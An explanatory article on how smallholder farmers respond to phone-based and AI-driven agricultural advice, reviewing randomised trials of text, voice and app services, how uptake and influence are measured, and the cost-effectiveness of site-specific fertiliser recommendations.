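# When people follow machine advice, and when the choice is still theirs

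## What counts as advice, and what counts as following it?

Machine advice is advice that reaches a person through an automated system, such as a text message sent to thousands of phones at once, a recorded call, a weather forecast or an answer from a chatbot. Agronomists write every word of many farm text messages, and the computer only picks which farmer gets which one, whereas a chatbot composes its own answer. Either way, the person can usually ignore the advice. Much of the evidence on how people respond comes from small farms in Africa and South Asia, where governments, charities and companies send advice to farmers' phones and economists have tracked what the farmers do.

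### From visiting agents to chatbots

Farmers had advisers long before they had phones. Services that advise farmers are called agricultural extension, a term that Jones and Garforth, in *The history, development, and future of agricultural extension*, trace to the "university extension" lectures that Oxford and Cambridge began in 1867 to reach people in the industrial towns. The first modern farm service began slightly earlier, in 1847, when the British viceroy in Ireland pressed an agricultural society to send travelling instructors into the districts worst hit by the potato famine. They showed small farmers how to grow root crops other than potatoes. Travelling teachers spread through Germany from the 1850s, France paid for a national service from 1879, and the United States set up its Cooperative Extension Service in 1914 to spread useful information and "to encourage the application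 of the same". Most services have only encouraged farmers to follow their advice, but from 1910 Japanese law obliged farmers to join a village agricultural society and adopt what its extension workers recommended, which people came to call "forced extension".

Sending a person to every farm is expensive, and the big schemes of the twentieth century mostly failed because of that cost. Anderson and Feder (2004), in *Agricultural Extension*, describe the "training and visit" system, which the World Bank promoted in more than 70 countries between 1975 and 1995. Agents visited a few chosen "contact farmers" every two weeks and relied on them to tell their neighbours. The system cost 25–40% more than the systems it replaced, agents often had nothing new to say by the next visit, and most of these services collapsed once the World Bank's money stopped. Farmer field schools, which gave groups of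 20 to 25 farmers a season of practical sessions, also struggled with the cost per farmer.

Extension workers are still scarce. According to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*, most countries have one extension agent for every 1,000 to 2,000 farmers, and some places have far fewer. For the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, the Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare's *Vacancies of Agricultural Extension Officers in Uttar Pradesh* (2025), a reply to a question in parliament, lists 9,071 extension workers and 31.2 million farmers, or one worker for about 3,400 farmers. In the state's Pratapgarh district, there is one for almost 9,000. Figures for Nigeria range from one worker per 6,466 farm families, in Trust Radio's *1 extension worker for 6,466 farmers worrisome*, to one per 10,000 farmers, in AIT's *Lack Of Extension Services Stunts Agriculture Development,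 Food Security In Nigeria* (2026). These ratios are rough because they depend on who counts as a farmer and who counts as an extension worker, but in all of them each worker has too many farmers to visit regularly.

A digital advisory service delivers farming advice by phone, through text messages, recorded calls, apps or chatbots, and each extra message costs the sender almost nothing. Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach (2019), in *Realizing the potential of digital development*, compare these channels. Texts work on the most basic phones but exclude people who cannot read, some farmers get lost in voice menus, and pictures and video need a smartphone. Chatbots such as FarmerChat, from the non-profit Digital Green, add conversation. Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, trace a call from a bean farmer in Kenya who asks in Swahili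 when to plant. Software transcribes and translates her question, fetches a weather forecast and looks up planting advice. A language model then writes a reply, and she hears it in Swahili five to eight seconds later. India's government launched its own AI service, Bharat-VISTAAR, in February 2026. Agrawal (2025), in *Changing Role of Agricultural Extension in India*, argues that extension work has shifted from passing on new techniques to helping farmers with questions like whether to sow now or wait. Still, the World Bank estimates that fewer than 10% of farmers in many countries of sub-Saharan Africa use any digital farming technology.

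### Why farms are a good place to look

A farmer who gets a text about fertiliser decides for herself whether to follow it, and she can ignore it without explaining herself to anyone. If she follows bad advice, she loses money and perhaps part of the harvest, while the sender loses nothing. Her aims may also differ from the sender's. J-PAL's *Improving agricultural information and extension services to increase small-scale farmer productivity* (2023), a review of 41 randomised evaluations by a network of development economists, points out that official recommendations often aim at the largest harvest, which may not be the most profitable one. A farmer who rejects the advice is therefore not necessarily making a mistake.

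Farming also leaves evidence of what farmers chose to do. A few weeks into the season, a passer-by can tell roughly when a farmer planted a field, and shops keep records of what they sell. Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues (2025) relied heavily on such records in *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change*. Between 2015 and 2019, they ran six trials of text messages about fertiliser and agricultural lime, a cheap powder that makes acidic soil less acidic, with more than 128,000 farmers in Kenya and Rwanda. In three of the trials, they handed out discount coupons and had local shops record who redeemed them. In the other three, they used the order books of One Acre Fund, a social enterprise that sells seed and fertiliser to farmers on credit.

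Purchase records are better evidence than what farmers say, because people who have just received advice may say out of politeness that they followed it. But the records miss lime bought at shops outside the scheme, and they count a farmer as following the advice even if she leaves the lime in her shed all season.

### Information, recommendation, default, decision

The example of lime shows the differences between information, a recommendation, a default and a decision, which people often confuse. "The soil in your area is acidic" is information, and the farmer has to work out for herself what to do about it. "Put lime on your maize" is a recommendation because it picks out one action. A default is what happens if she does nothing. If a supplier added a bag of lime to every order unless the customer crossed it out, a lot of lime might end up on fields without anyone having advised it. The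 decision is the act that settles the matter, here buying and spreading the lime. In Kenya the farmer makes that decision. In Japan after 1910, extension workers still issued what they called recommendations, but the law had taken the decision away from the farmer.

Real messages can be hard to classify as information or recommendation. One of the Kenyan trials compared a text that gave the purpose of lime with a more specific one that cited local soil tests and suggested quantities. KALRO, Kenya's public agricultural research organisation, told farmers to test their soil and use lime if it was acidic. That is sensible advice, but it makes "following" hard to define. A farmer who tests her soil, finds that it is not acidic and buys no lime has done what KALRO asked. Fabregas and colleagues would have counted her as not following, because they treated buying lime as compliance, on the ground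 that the whole region's soil is acidic. That is probably true of most farms there, but it is still an assumption, and every figure for "following" depends on a similar one.

### Using a service, agreeing with it, being influenced by it

People who run advisory services like to report uptake, a general word for people acting on advice. It can cover several quite different measurements.

One of them is use, and reasonable measures of it can give very different results. In two of the Kenyan trials, 95% of the farmers offered the texts agreed to receive them. The sending system could not show whether anybody opened a text, so the researchers later asked farmers whether they had received farming information that way. Between 54% and 92% said yes, depending on the trial. One Acre Fund also ran a hotline for farmers with further questions about lime, and fewer than 1% called it.

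Agreement is the share of people whose action matches the recommendation, whatever the reason. Fabregas and colleagues scored a farmer as following the lime advice if she used lime where local soil data indicated a need for it, or used none where the data indicated no need. In two of the trials, roughly a fifth of the farmers were in areas where the data indicated no need. A farmer in such an area who was sent no messages, had never heard of lime and bought none still counts as following the advice. This is the correct procedure, because the researchers need to measure farmers with and without the messages in the same way.

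Influence is the part of agreement that the advice caused. If 34 in 100 farmers who get a text advising them to buy lime do so, and 30 in 100 otherwise similar farmers buy it without one, then agreement is 34% and influence is 4 percentage points. A provider that advertised "34% adoption" would be accurate but very misleading. The 4 points are also a net figure, so the result would be the same if the text had persuaded six farmers in 100 and put off two.

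Whether the farmers were right to listen is a separate question, which researchers discuss in terms of reliance. Overreliance is following advice that is wrong for one's own case when one could have done better without it. For example, a farmer might know from a soil test that her plot is not acidic but buy lime because a text told her the area is. Underreliance is rejecting advice that would have improved one's decision, as when a farmer with acidic soil and poor maize mistakes the text for spam and deletes it. Appropriate reliance is following advice when it is better than one's own judgment and not otherwise. A farmer might accept what a text tells her about acidity, which she cannot see, but ignore its planting date because her low-lying field is still under water.

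Sorting real farmers into these categories is much harder than defining the categories, because someone has to know what would have been best on each plot. Fabregas and colleagues looked at more than 9,000 soil tests from the areas they studied. Where the services recommended lime, 68% of samples fell below pH 5.5, a standard threshold for soil too acidic for maize, and 90% fell below 6.0. So the share of farmers who got the lime advice without needing it could be about a third or about a tenth, depending on the threshold. The tests are also noisy. When the same laboratory unknowingly tested a batch of samples twice, the two sets of results had a correlation of only 0.7. And on One Acre Fund's experimental plots, lime did about as much for maize above pH 5.5 as below it. The answer mattered little here, because farmers who got the messages spent less than a dollar extra on lime.

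### How a trial isolates influence

Measuring influence means knowing what farmers would have done without the advice, which nobody can observe. Comparing farmers who get advice with farmers who don't is a poor substitute. As Anderson and Feder explain, extension agents tend to visit larger and better-off farmers, and the farmers who seek advice are the ones with most to gain from it, so the two groups would differ even if the advice were worthless. Weather, prices and credit make the effect of advice even harder to isolate. Early evaluations of extension in Kenya reported remarkably high returns, but a later one with better data found no measurable effect on how much farmers grew.

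A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to groups by chance. In one of the Kenyan trials, researchers randomly assigned 5,890 customers of farm-supply shops to get texts, texts plus a phone call or the offer of one, or neither. The farmers who got neither are the control group. Because only chance separates the groups, they should be alike on average in soil, wealth, curiosity and everything else, and the larger the trial, the closer the match. Control farmers received the same discount coupons as everyone else, so the discount could not explain a difference in purchases. But farmers who got texts could still pass the advice on to control farmers, which could shrink the difference. In Rwanda the researchers therefore randomised whole farmer groups, so that in some groups nobody got a message.

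For each trial Fabregas and colleagues then estimated a simple equation:

*y*ᵢ = α + β · *Treatment*ᵢ + γₖ + εᵢ

Here *y*ᵢ is 1 if farmer *i* followed the recommendation and 0 if she did not. *Treatment*ᵢ is 1 if the lottery assigned her to get messages. Where the researchers drew lots within blocks of similar farmers, γₖ adjusts for the block, and εᵢ stands for everything else about her. With no blocks, α is the share of the control group that followed the recommendation, and β is the treatment group's share minus the control group's.

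That gap, β, is the intention-to-treat effect, the difference in outcome between everyone offered the advice and everyone not offered it, whether or not they read it. A farmer whose number was wrong, or whose phone was dead all season, stays in the group that was due to get messages. Farmers who read their messages are probably keener than those who don't, so dropping the rest would bring back the bias that the lottery removed. Keeping them in dilutes the effect. If half the farmers read a text, and reading it raises purchases by 4 points, the intention-to-treat effect is 2 points. Fabregas and colleagues chose not to scale the figure back up because they did not trust farmers' recollections of what they had received. The diluted figure is arguably more useful to an agency deciding whether to run a service, since its own phone list will have wrong numbers too.

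Pooling all six trials, they report an odds ratio of 1.22 for following the recommendations, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.16 to 1.29. The odds of following are the share who follow divided by the share who do not, and the odds ratio is the odds among farmers offered the advice divided by the odds in the control group. If 10% of farmers would use a practice anyway, their odds are 0.10/0.90, or 0.111. Multiplying by 1.22 raises the odds to 0.136. Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds converts them back to a share, which gives 0.136/1.136, or about 12%. If 30% would use the practice anyway, the odds rise from 0.429 to 0.523, and the share rises to about 34%.

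So an odds ratio of 1.22 means that 2 more farmers in every hundred took the advice in one case and 4 more in the other, not 22 more. Researchers use odds ratios because the increase in percentage points depends on the starting share. In the trials covered by the 2019 review by Fabregas and colleagues, the share of control farmers who bought the recommended inputs ranged from 3% to 32%. Where only 3% buy, a ratio of 1.22 adds less than one farmer in a hundred. The six programmes' effects averaged about 2 percentage points and clearly differed on that measure, but the researchers could not tell them apart in odds ratios.

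## How much do phone messages change what farmers do?

The text messages that Fabregas and colleagues studied in Kenya and Rwanda led about 2 more farmers in every hundred to follow the advice. That figure is an average across six programmes. KALRO ran one of them, and One Acre Fund ran three, two in Kenya and one in Rwanda. Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), a research organisation, ran the other two in Kenya with Precision Development (PxD), a non-profit that sends farmers advice by phone. All six programmes promoted lime, and four also recommended fertilisers, mostly types that few local farmers used. KALRO sent each farmer 21 texts over a season, two of them about lime, while some of One Acre Fund's customers in Rwanda got a single text.

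### Six trials and one small effect

For lime, with purchases as the measure, the trials came out like this:

| Programme | Farmers | Control farmers who followed the lime advice | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KALRO, Kenya | 773 | 12% | 0.87 (0.53–1.42) |
| IPA and PxD, Kenya, 2016 | 1,897 | 25% | 1.15 (0.86–1.54) |
| IPA and PxD, Kenya, 2017 | 5,890 | 30% | 1.31 (1.10–1.56) |
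| One Acre Fund, Kenya, 2017 | 4,884 | 10% | 1.38 (1.14–1.67) |
| One Acre Fund, Kenya, 2018 | 32,572 | 32% | 1.15 (1.08–1.22) |
| One Acre Fund, Rwanda | 82,873 | 4% | 1.17 (1.04–1.32) |
| All six | 128,889 | | 1.19 (1.11–1.27) |

KALRO's texts probably didn't put farmers off lime, even though their odds ratio is below 1, the value that means no effect. The trial was small, its confidence interval runs from a large fall in purchases to a large rise, and shops recorded the purchases a season after the texts went out. The 2016 trial by IPA and PxD has the same odds ratio as One Acre Fund's 2018 trial, but only One Acre Fund's had enough farmers to rule out chance.

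Many researchers have called the evidence on phone messages mixed. A company's texts to Kenyan sugar cane growers raised yields in one trial and had no clear effect in another, and texts with prices, weather and crop advice had no measurable effect in India. Fabregas and colleagues argue that much of this disagreement may come from trials too small to detect small effects. Their own results fit that view, though six trials are too few to settle it.

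The pooled estimate is an average of the trials, each weighted by 1/(τ² + σ²). Here τ² is an estimate of how much the true effects vary between programmes, and σ² is the trial's own sampling variance, which shrinks as the trial grows, so larger trials get more weight. One Acre Fund's three trials make up 77% of the weight in the headline odds ratio of 1.22, which covers all the recommended inputs and practices. Its customers already had training and could order lime on credit, so the pooled figure mostly describes farmers who could act on a text fairly easily. But the shop customers in the 2017 trial by IPA and PxD, most of whom lacked that support, responded at least as strongly.

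Farmers who got the texts had 1.27 times the odds of following the fertiliser advice, but this was an increase of only 1 percentage point because so few farmers bought the recommended types to begin with. Some buyers seem to have switched from other fertilisers, since the overall rise in fertiliser purchases could be due to chance. Purchases of inputs that the texts did not mention stayed the same.

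The texts had a larger effect on knowledge. In the four trials with a follow-up survey, interviewers asked farmers how to reduce soil acidity, without suggesting answers. About a third of control farmers named lime, and the texts raised that share by 8 percentage points. Farmers may also have passed the advice on. In some Rwandan farmer groups, One Acre Fund texted only half the members with phones. The other half had 14% higher odds of buying lime than farmers in groups that got no texts. A cruder comparison across One Acre Fund's three trials showed no such effect.

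### Teaching and reminding

The effect of the texts seems to have faded after they stopped, which suggests they did not work only by teaching, since a farmer who learns that lime treats acid soil should still know it next year. Among farmers who got texts in one season only, the odds ratio in the following season was 1.06 for lime and 1.08 for fertiliser. Neither differed clearly from 1, but neither differed clearly from the first season's figure either, so the fading is likely rather than certain. Where the organisations texted farmers again in the second season, the effect on lime purchases persisted, with an odds ratio of 1.29.

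Farmers who had already heard of lime, or used it, responded about as much as those who had not. If the messages worked by teaching, they should have had more effect on the farmers who were new to lime. Sending the same text again also raised purchases, though the second copy taught nothing new. One Acre Fund randomly varied how many times farmers got a message, a few days apart, and each extra text raised lime purchases by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points on average. All of that gain came from getting at least two texts, and further ones made no clear difference.

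Fabregas and colleagues take this to mean that the texts work partly by reminding farmers about lime when they are about to buy inputs. That is a reasonable interpretation, but the evidence allows others. A second text also reaches farmers who deleted the first or had no signal that day. People also forget lessons. *Text-message business training helped Kenyan entrepreneurs briefly, but gains faded* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a trial in which lessons by text improved small business owners' knowledge and management, but the measured gains had gone a year after the launch. A third possibility is that farmers tried lime, were disappointed and gave it up, but then a second season of texts should have worked less well than the first, and it did not.

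Several attempts to make the messages more persuasive failed. One Acre Fund tested texts that stressed higher yields, encouraged farmers to experiment, compared them with other farmers or tried to build their confidence. It also tested the wording "avoid a yield loss" against "increase yields". No version consistently beat the plain message, and writing "your family" instead of "you" made farmers less likely to buy lime. In the 2017 trial by IPA and PxD, some farmers also got a call from a field officer, who repeated the advice and answered questions. The call made more of them aware of lime, but they were no more likely to follow the advice than farmers who got only texts. When the researchers offered a free call instead of making one, 13% of farmers asked for it.

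If the texts are mainly reminders, these failures are less surprising, because a better argument for lime does little for a farmer who is already convinced but hasn't got round to buying any.

### Rice farmers in Odisha

A recorded call can hold much more than a text. In *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) tested Ama Krushi, a free voice service that PxD built with the state government of Odisha, India, and later handed over to it. Farmers get a recorded message about once a week, tailored to their district, land type and planting method, and they can record questions for an agronomist to answer. The researchers recruited 13,675 rice farmers who were interested in such a service and invited a random half to register. Few farmers in the five study districts used the service yet, and the districts were not chosen at random, as PxD's *Customized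 digital advice can help farmers reduce crop loss* notes.

Nearly everyone invited registered, but they didn't hear most of the advice. In the first season, the average farmer in the first group of recruits answered 55% of the calls and heard about half of each one she answered, for a total of 28 minutes of advice. Only 4% of the group recorded a question. By the second season, the group answered 40% of calls.

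Follow-up surveys covered only this first group of 5,204 farmers, about 80% of whom answered at least one. Farmers with access to the service scored 0.11 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) higher on a test of farming knowledge. A gain of that size would move a farmer from the middle of the ranking to just above the 54th percentile. Their use of recommended practices rose by 0.05 to 0.11 standard deviations, depending on the year and the set of practices, though the 0.05 increase could be due to chance. For single practices, such as replacing old seed or applying zinc, the gains were a few percentage points, similar to those from the African texts.

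Over the two seasons, yields rose by 1.7% and the total rice harvest by 4.1%, or about 100 kg per farmer. The harvest grew faster than the yield partly because farmers who had started with low yields planted more land. In the second year, the service also cut the share of farmers who lost more than half their crop, from 21% to about 19%. The benefits seem to have depended on the weather. Where rainfall was scarce in the second year, severe losses fell by about a fifth, but where a river burst its banks, the service made no difference. The flood came without warning early in the growing season, and advice could have done little about it.

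All of these results depend on what farmers said, and a farmer who has had two years of free advice may want to report a good harvest. So Cole and colleagues also used satellite data to estimate yields. They mapped each farmer's main rice plot, cut and weighed rice on other plots to get 1,247 measured yields, and trained a model to predict yield from how green a plot looked in the satellite data. The predicted yields showed a small gain in the first year and none in the second.

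Cole and colleagues suspect that by the second year farmers had changed which part of the plot they planted, making the old boundaries wrong. They may be right, but the measure was weak anyway. The model's typical error was 1,194 kg per hectare, on an average yield of 3,227 kg, and the main plot made up less than 15% of a farmer's rice land. The measure was more useful as a check on the survey, since the estimated effect was about the same for farmers who answered the survey as for the whole sample. The second-year survey gains remain unconfirmed. Two of the four researchers work for PxD, and Cole sits on its board, as does Kremer, who worked on the East African trials.

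### Cotton farmers in Gujarat

Ama Krushi grew out of an earlier service in Gujarat. In *'Mobile'ising Agricultural Advice*, Cole and Fernando (2020) tested that service on 1,200 cotton-growing households between 2011 and 2013. A third got nothing, a third got weekly recorded calls and a free hotline, and a third got the same plus one in-person session a year with an agronomist. Almost 90% of farmers with access called the hotline at least once, and 40% asked a question, ten times the share in Odisha's first season. On a ten-point scale, their trust in phone advice ended up almost 6 points higher than the control group's, which was close to zero.

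Their farming changed less. Use of the recommended inputs for cotton rose by 0.13 standard deviations, and use of one recommended seed rose by 6 percentage points. Comparing so many inputs will produce some differences of this size by chance, and after Cole and Fernando corrected for that, the overall gain was no longer statistically significant. Farmers initially answered 14 of 44 basic quiz questions correctly, and the service added roughly a third of one correct answer. Farmers with access spent about 8% more on inputs, but neither yields nor profits rose measurably. An early draft, *'Mobile'izing Agricultural Advice* (Cole and Fernando, 2016), reported yield gains of 28% for cumin and, among farmers who got reminder calls, 8.6% for cotton. The published article instead puts the average change for both crops at around 1%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

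Cole and Fernando also asked farmers for their most important source of information on each decision, and found that the phone only partly replaced other sources. After the service began, about 29% of farmers with access named the phone for weather, 17% for pests, 9% for fertiliser and 5% for the choice of crop. In the first year, fewer relied on shopkeepers for advice about cotton pesticides, a drop of 7 percentage points. This was probably good, since the shopkeepers earn commission, and an audit of 36 nearby shops found that they often recommended pesticides that no longer worked on the main pests. But by the end of the second year, farmers with access relied on shopkeepers slightly more than the control group did for cotton fertiliser and for planting cumin. They seem to have added the phone to the sources they already consulted, and to have used it mostly for things that change from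 week to week.

### Compared with advice in person

Advice given in person also seems to have modest effects. In Gujarat, a yearly session with an agronomist led farmers to use the phone service for about an hour more over two years, but otherwise rarely changed the results. In western Kenya, KALRO held field days where farmers could look at test plots and ask questions. These raised lime purchases by about 4 percentage points, twice the average effect of texts. Fabregas and colleagues list effects of similar size from other programmes. Training through local lead farmers in Malawi increased the use of planting pits by 3 to 7 points, and videos in Uganda increased the use of chemical fertiliser by 5 points.

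An in-person approach worked much better than phone messages. One Acre Fund paid its field officers in western Kenya half a dollar for each farmer who bought lime, and purchases rose by 13 percentage points.

In *Phygital extension drives climate-resilient smallholder transitions*, Mishra, Roopa and Bhatt (2026) randomly divided 160 villages in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh into four groups. In the first, trained agents passed on advice from an app. In the second, farmers used the app themselves, in the third they had both the app and an agent, and in the fourth they had neither. Between 2023 and 2025, the use of drainage ditches rose by 40 to 49 percentage points more in the app-only and combined villages than in the villages with neither. For mulching (covering the soil to keep it moist), the gap was 19 to 23 points. The use of practices that were already common, such as manure and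 low earth walls to hold water, hardly changed. In their summary, Mishra and colleagues credit the combination of a digital system and an in-person agent, but farmers who had only the app did better than farmers who had only the agent.

These gains are about ten to twenty times those of the African texts and are hard to take at face value. Mishra and colleagues measured adoption by asking farmers, even though surveyors could have checked for something as visible as a drainage ditch. Fewer than half the households in the app-only villages owned a smartphone, and in those that did, a schoolchild often operated it. Two of the three authors work for Grameen Foundation India, a non-profit. The ranking of the three methods may be more reliable than the size of the effects, because the same bias in farmers' answers could have affected all three.

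### When a small effect is worth paying for

Bulk texts cost so little that a programme can pay for itself even if it persuades very few farmers. Fabregas and colleagues give the example of a programme that sends each farmer three texts about lime, at one cent each. It persuades about 2 in 100 farmers to try lime, so each new user costs $1.50. A KALRO field day cost $9 for each farmer who came. Even if only a fifth of that counts as the cost of teaching about lime, each new user cost between $38 and $46. One Acre Fund's payments to field officers, plus a day's training, came to $1.88.

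None of the six trials measured harvests, so we can only roughly estimate how much farmers gain. The texts led farmers who were due to get them to buy an average of 1.18 kg more lime each. Agronomists' trials in the region suggest that 10 kg of lime yields about 10 kg more maize, worth roughly $2.10 after costs. The average gain is therefore 0.118 × $2.10, or about 25 cents a farmer. That is about eight times the cost of the texts, or about 83 times at bulk rates of a tenth of a cent per text. These ratios leave out the salaries of staff who write the messages and maintain the phone lists. With 10,000 farmers, the total benefit is around $2,500, which would not pay for much staff time, but with a million farmers it is $250,000.

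Voice services cost more. Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive* gives an average of $1.75 per farmer per year across 15 services in 2021. The Gujarat service cost about $7 per farmer for nine months, and farmers were willing to pay about $2 for it. Ama Krushi cut its yearly cost per farmer from 76 cents in 2021 to roughly 20 cents by 2023, when it reached more than 5 million farmers. Cole and colleagues estimate that its long-run benefits are about ten times its costs. That estimate is less reliable than it looks because it uses the rise in profits in areas that had too much rain in 2021, and the researchers made so many comparisons that the rise could be chance.

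By the same arithmetic, about 98 in every 100 farmers did what they would have done anyway, unless the texts put some farmers off while persuading others. Some of the 98 may have wanted lime and lacked the money, so this does not prove that they all chose freely, but the texts plainly did not determine what they did. The senders also did not need them to comply, because at one cent a text, the lime messages would cover their cost if they persuaded only about one farmer in 400. An organisation can therefore afford to send the messages without pressing farmers to follow them.

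Field officers on commission cost nearly the same per new user as texts, but they changed the purchases of about six times as many farmers. They also earned nothing from a customer who thought it over and said no. A funder who compared only the cost per new user would miss both differences.

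## Is advice fitted to a farmer's own field followed more?

The texts about lime in Kenya and Rwanda were fitted to an area at best, although soil can differ a lot between neighbouring fields. Site-specific advice tells each farmer how much fertiliser to use on her own plot. It costs more to produce than general advice, so it has to achieve more to be worth the money. In most of the trials below, farmers did not follow it noticeably more than general advice, and those who responded usually moved only part of the way to the recommended amount. Some farmers still got better harvests.

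### How a dose is worked out

A crop needs a certain amount of each nutrient to reach a given yield. The soil supplies some of it, and fertiliser has to make up the rest. Plants take up only part of the fertiliser that a farmer spreads, so the dose has to be bigger than the shortfall. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

*F* = (*U* − *S*) / *R*

Here *F* is the dose, *U* is the amount of nutrient the crop must take up to reach the target yield, *S* is the amount the soil supplies, and *R* is the share of the fertiliser that ends up in the crop. Suppose a farmer wants 5 tonnes of maize from a hectare, and the crop takes up 20 kg of nitrogen per tonne, so *U* is 100 kg. If the soil supplies 50 kg and the crop recovers 40% of the fertiliser, the dose is (100 − 50) / 0.4 = 125 kg of nitrogen. Urea, a common fertiliser, is 46% nitrogen, so she needs about 272 kg of it.

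Dividing by *R* magnifies any mistake in the other numbers. If the soil actually supplies 60 kg, the right dose is 100 kg, so a 10 kg error in the soil estimate becomes a 25 kg error in the dose. The target yield can matter even more. If poor rain limits the harvest to 4 tonnes, she needed only 75 kg, which could not have been predicted from a soil test.

Real tools are more elaborate and get their numbers in different ways. In Bangladesh, a government laboratory measures five nutrients in a soil sample and sets a dose of each fertiliser for each type of rice, without considering fertiliser prices (Beg, Islam and Rahman, 2023, *Information and Behavior*). Nutrient Expert, an app for extension agents, needs no laboratory. *Digital extension, price risk, and farm performance* (Oyinbo, Chamberlin and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works in Nigeria. The agent enters the plot's past yields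 and fertiliser use, the colour and texture of the soil, recent droughts or floods, and local prices. A model calibrated on field trials in the region estimates how maize on that plot would respond to each nutrient. The app then converts the best dose into the cheapest mix of fertilisers on sale nearby.

Laboratory tests aren't exact either. In East Africa, repeated acidity tests had a correlation of 0.7. If the errors in the two rounds were independent, about 70% of the variation between results reflects real differences in soil and the rest is noise. If a farmer's test gives a pH of 5.2 in an area where the average is 5.8, a better estimate for her soil is then about 5.4 (0.7 × 5.2 + 0.3 × 5.8). When Fabregas and colleagues corrected for this noise, the estimated share of soils below pH 6.0 in the areas where the services recommended lime rose from 90% to over 96%. Some error remains even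 after the correction, because soil from another corner of the same field might have given a different result.

Averaging many soil tests removes most of the noise, but the average may not describe any particular field. Bangladesh's official local recommendations use one soil sample for every 200 hectares, or roughly one for every 330 plots. Beg and colleagues compared these recommendations with soil tests from individual plots and found almost no relationship for any nutrient except zinc. The local doses of triple superphosphate (TSP), a phosphate fertiliser, were also about a third of the doses based on farmers' own soil tests. Noise in the tests could explain some of the weak relationship, but it is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the average doses.

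### Fitted advice against general advice

More detailed texts made no measurable difference to lime purchases in East Africa. In the 2016 trial by IPA and PxD, farmers whose texts cited local soil tests and quantities learned more about lime than those who got general texts, but were no more likely to buy it. One Acre Fund's 2017 trial had a similar result with texts that gave the area's predicted acidity, the amount of lime to use and the gain to expect. Both trials were too small to detect a difference of one percentage point, which would have been half the average effect of texting farmers. The details also described the area rather than the farmer's own field, so the trials tested advice that sounded precise more than advice fitted to a field.

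Corral and her colleagues tested fit more directly with 678 maize farmers in the Mexican state of Tlaxcala. According to J-PAL's *Encouraging Technology Adoption in Agriculture through Recommendations and In-Kind Transfers*, one group got recommendations based on soil from their own plots, and another got general recommendations for their locality. Both groups also got visits from advisers and a grant of about $150 for the recommended inputs. *Autonomy and Specificity in Agricultural Technology Adoption* (Corral 2020) reports that plot-level advice did not increase adoption. But the trial had five groups averaging about 135 farmers each, so it could have detected only a fairly large difference.

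The best evidence for fitted advice comes from rice farmers in Nigeria. In *One size fits all?* (2020), Arouna, Michler and colleagues tested RiceAdvice, an app that extension agents use to work out a fertiliser dose with the farmer. Households that got only this advice raised their yields by 7% and their profits by 10%. The control group also got advice from an extension agent, but it was the same for everyone, so contact with an agent cannot account for the gains. The app may have helped by fitting the dose to the farmer's budget rather than to the soil, since AfricaRice's *RiceVideos* says farmers can choose a target yield they can afford. Three of the four authors work for AfricaRice, a research centre that promotes the app.

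### Part of the way to the dose

A farmer who is advised to use 240 kg of fertiliser and goes from 90 kg to 110 kg has responded to the advice without following it exactly. Counting only farmers who used the recommended dose would miss her response, but counting everyone who used more would overstate the advice's success. The two measures differed widely in the trial of Nutrient Expert.

Oyinbo and colleagues randomly assigned 99 villages in northern Nigeria, with 792 households, to three groups. Control farmers got the standard fertilizer recommendation, a total of 240 kg of nitrogen, phosphate and potash per hectare. In the second group, agents used the app to give each household a fertilizer dose for its main maize plot and the profit to expect. The third group got the same information as the second, plus a range of possible profits based on how maize prices had varied over nine years.

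The fitted doses varied from farm to farm, but in the first year they averaged 242 kg in the second group, almost exactly the standard amount. Farmers in that group had been using about 93 kg, so for most of them both recommendations meant using far more fertiliser.

After two years, farmers who got the fitted dose without the price range used about as much fertiliser as the control group. Those who also got the price range used 15 kg more per hectare, which closed about a tenth of the gap between their old dose and the recommended one. The 25% increase given in the paper's conclusion is for farmers who had started below the recommended rate.

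Farmers changed how they applied fertiliser much more readily than how much they used. Compared with the control group, the share who placed it in spots by the plants rose by 14 to 23 percentage points, and the share who split the nitrogen into several applications rose by 12 to 19 points. These instructions were the most followed part of the fitted advice, but they were the same for everyone who got them.

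Yields also rose from about 2.1 tonnes per hectare. By the second year, the gain was 0.2 tonnes for farmers given the fitted dose without the price range and 0.4 tonnes for those given both. Only the group given both had clearly higher net revenue, by 14%, or about $69 per hectare. The general instructions may account for much of the gain, but Oyinbo and colleagues had no group that got those instructions alone. The app had predicted yields of almost 6 tonnes per hectare for farmers who followed all its recommendations.

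Beg and colleagues randomly divided 970 rice farmers in Bangladesh into three groups. One group got a card with fertilizer doses based on a soil test of one of their own plots, another a card with the official doses for their area, and the third no recommendation. Trainers explained each card and worked through an example. More than 85% of farmers had been using too much triple superphosphate (TSP) fertilizer, typically three to six times the recommended amount, so following the advice often meant using less.

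Neither card changed the average amount of any fertiliser that farmers used. Farmers with soil tests ended up somewhat closer to their recommended dose of TSP, but the researchers made so many comparisons that this could be chance. Some of these farmers also switched to hybrid rice, which has a higher recommended dose. Switching closes much of the gap even if a farmer buys the same amount of TSP as before, so a farmer who ignored the recommendation would be counted as following it if compliance were measured by distance from the recommended dose.

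About 3 in 100 farmers with soil tests, and 4 in 100 with the official doses, stopped using TSP altogether. The official doses always included some TSP, so these farmers were right to use less but cut too much. Yields then fell by 4% and profits by 9% in the group with the official doses, but neither clearly changed in the group with soil tests.

Beg and colleagues attribute the lower yields to farmers who gave up TSP, but this can explain only a small part of the fall. If 4 in 100 farmers gave it up and this alone cut the average yield by 4%, those farmers would have had to lose their entire crop. Most of the loss probably came from chance or from other changes that the survey missed. The result is still a reason to check harvests before counting a change in fertiliser use as a success.

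### Cash, trust and the size of a bag

Poor farmers may follow less of the advice because they cannot afford to. In the Nutrient Expert trial, only households in the wealthier half clearly increased their fertiliser use. Oyinbo and colleagues also cite a trial in Tanzania by Harou and colleagues, in which soil-test advice raised fertiliser use and yields only when it came with a subsidy.

In Mexico, farmers who got advice without a grant took up 2.34 of nine recommended practices on average, and those who also got a grant took up about twice as many. Their yields were 12–17% higher than those of the comparison group, but their profits were not. *Appropriate Technology Use and Autonomy*, a revised version of the study, instead reports as its main result that the whole package of advice, visits and a grant reduced fertiliser use without reducing yields. That is arguably the better result, because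 farmers there had been using too much fertiliser.

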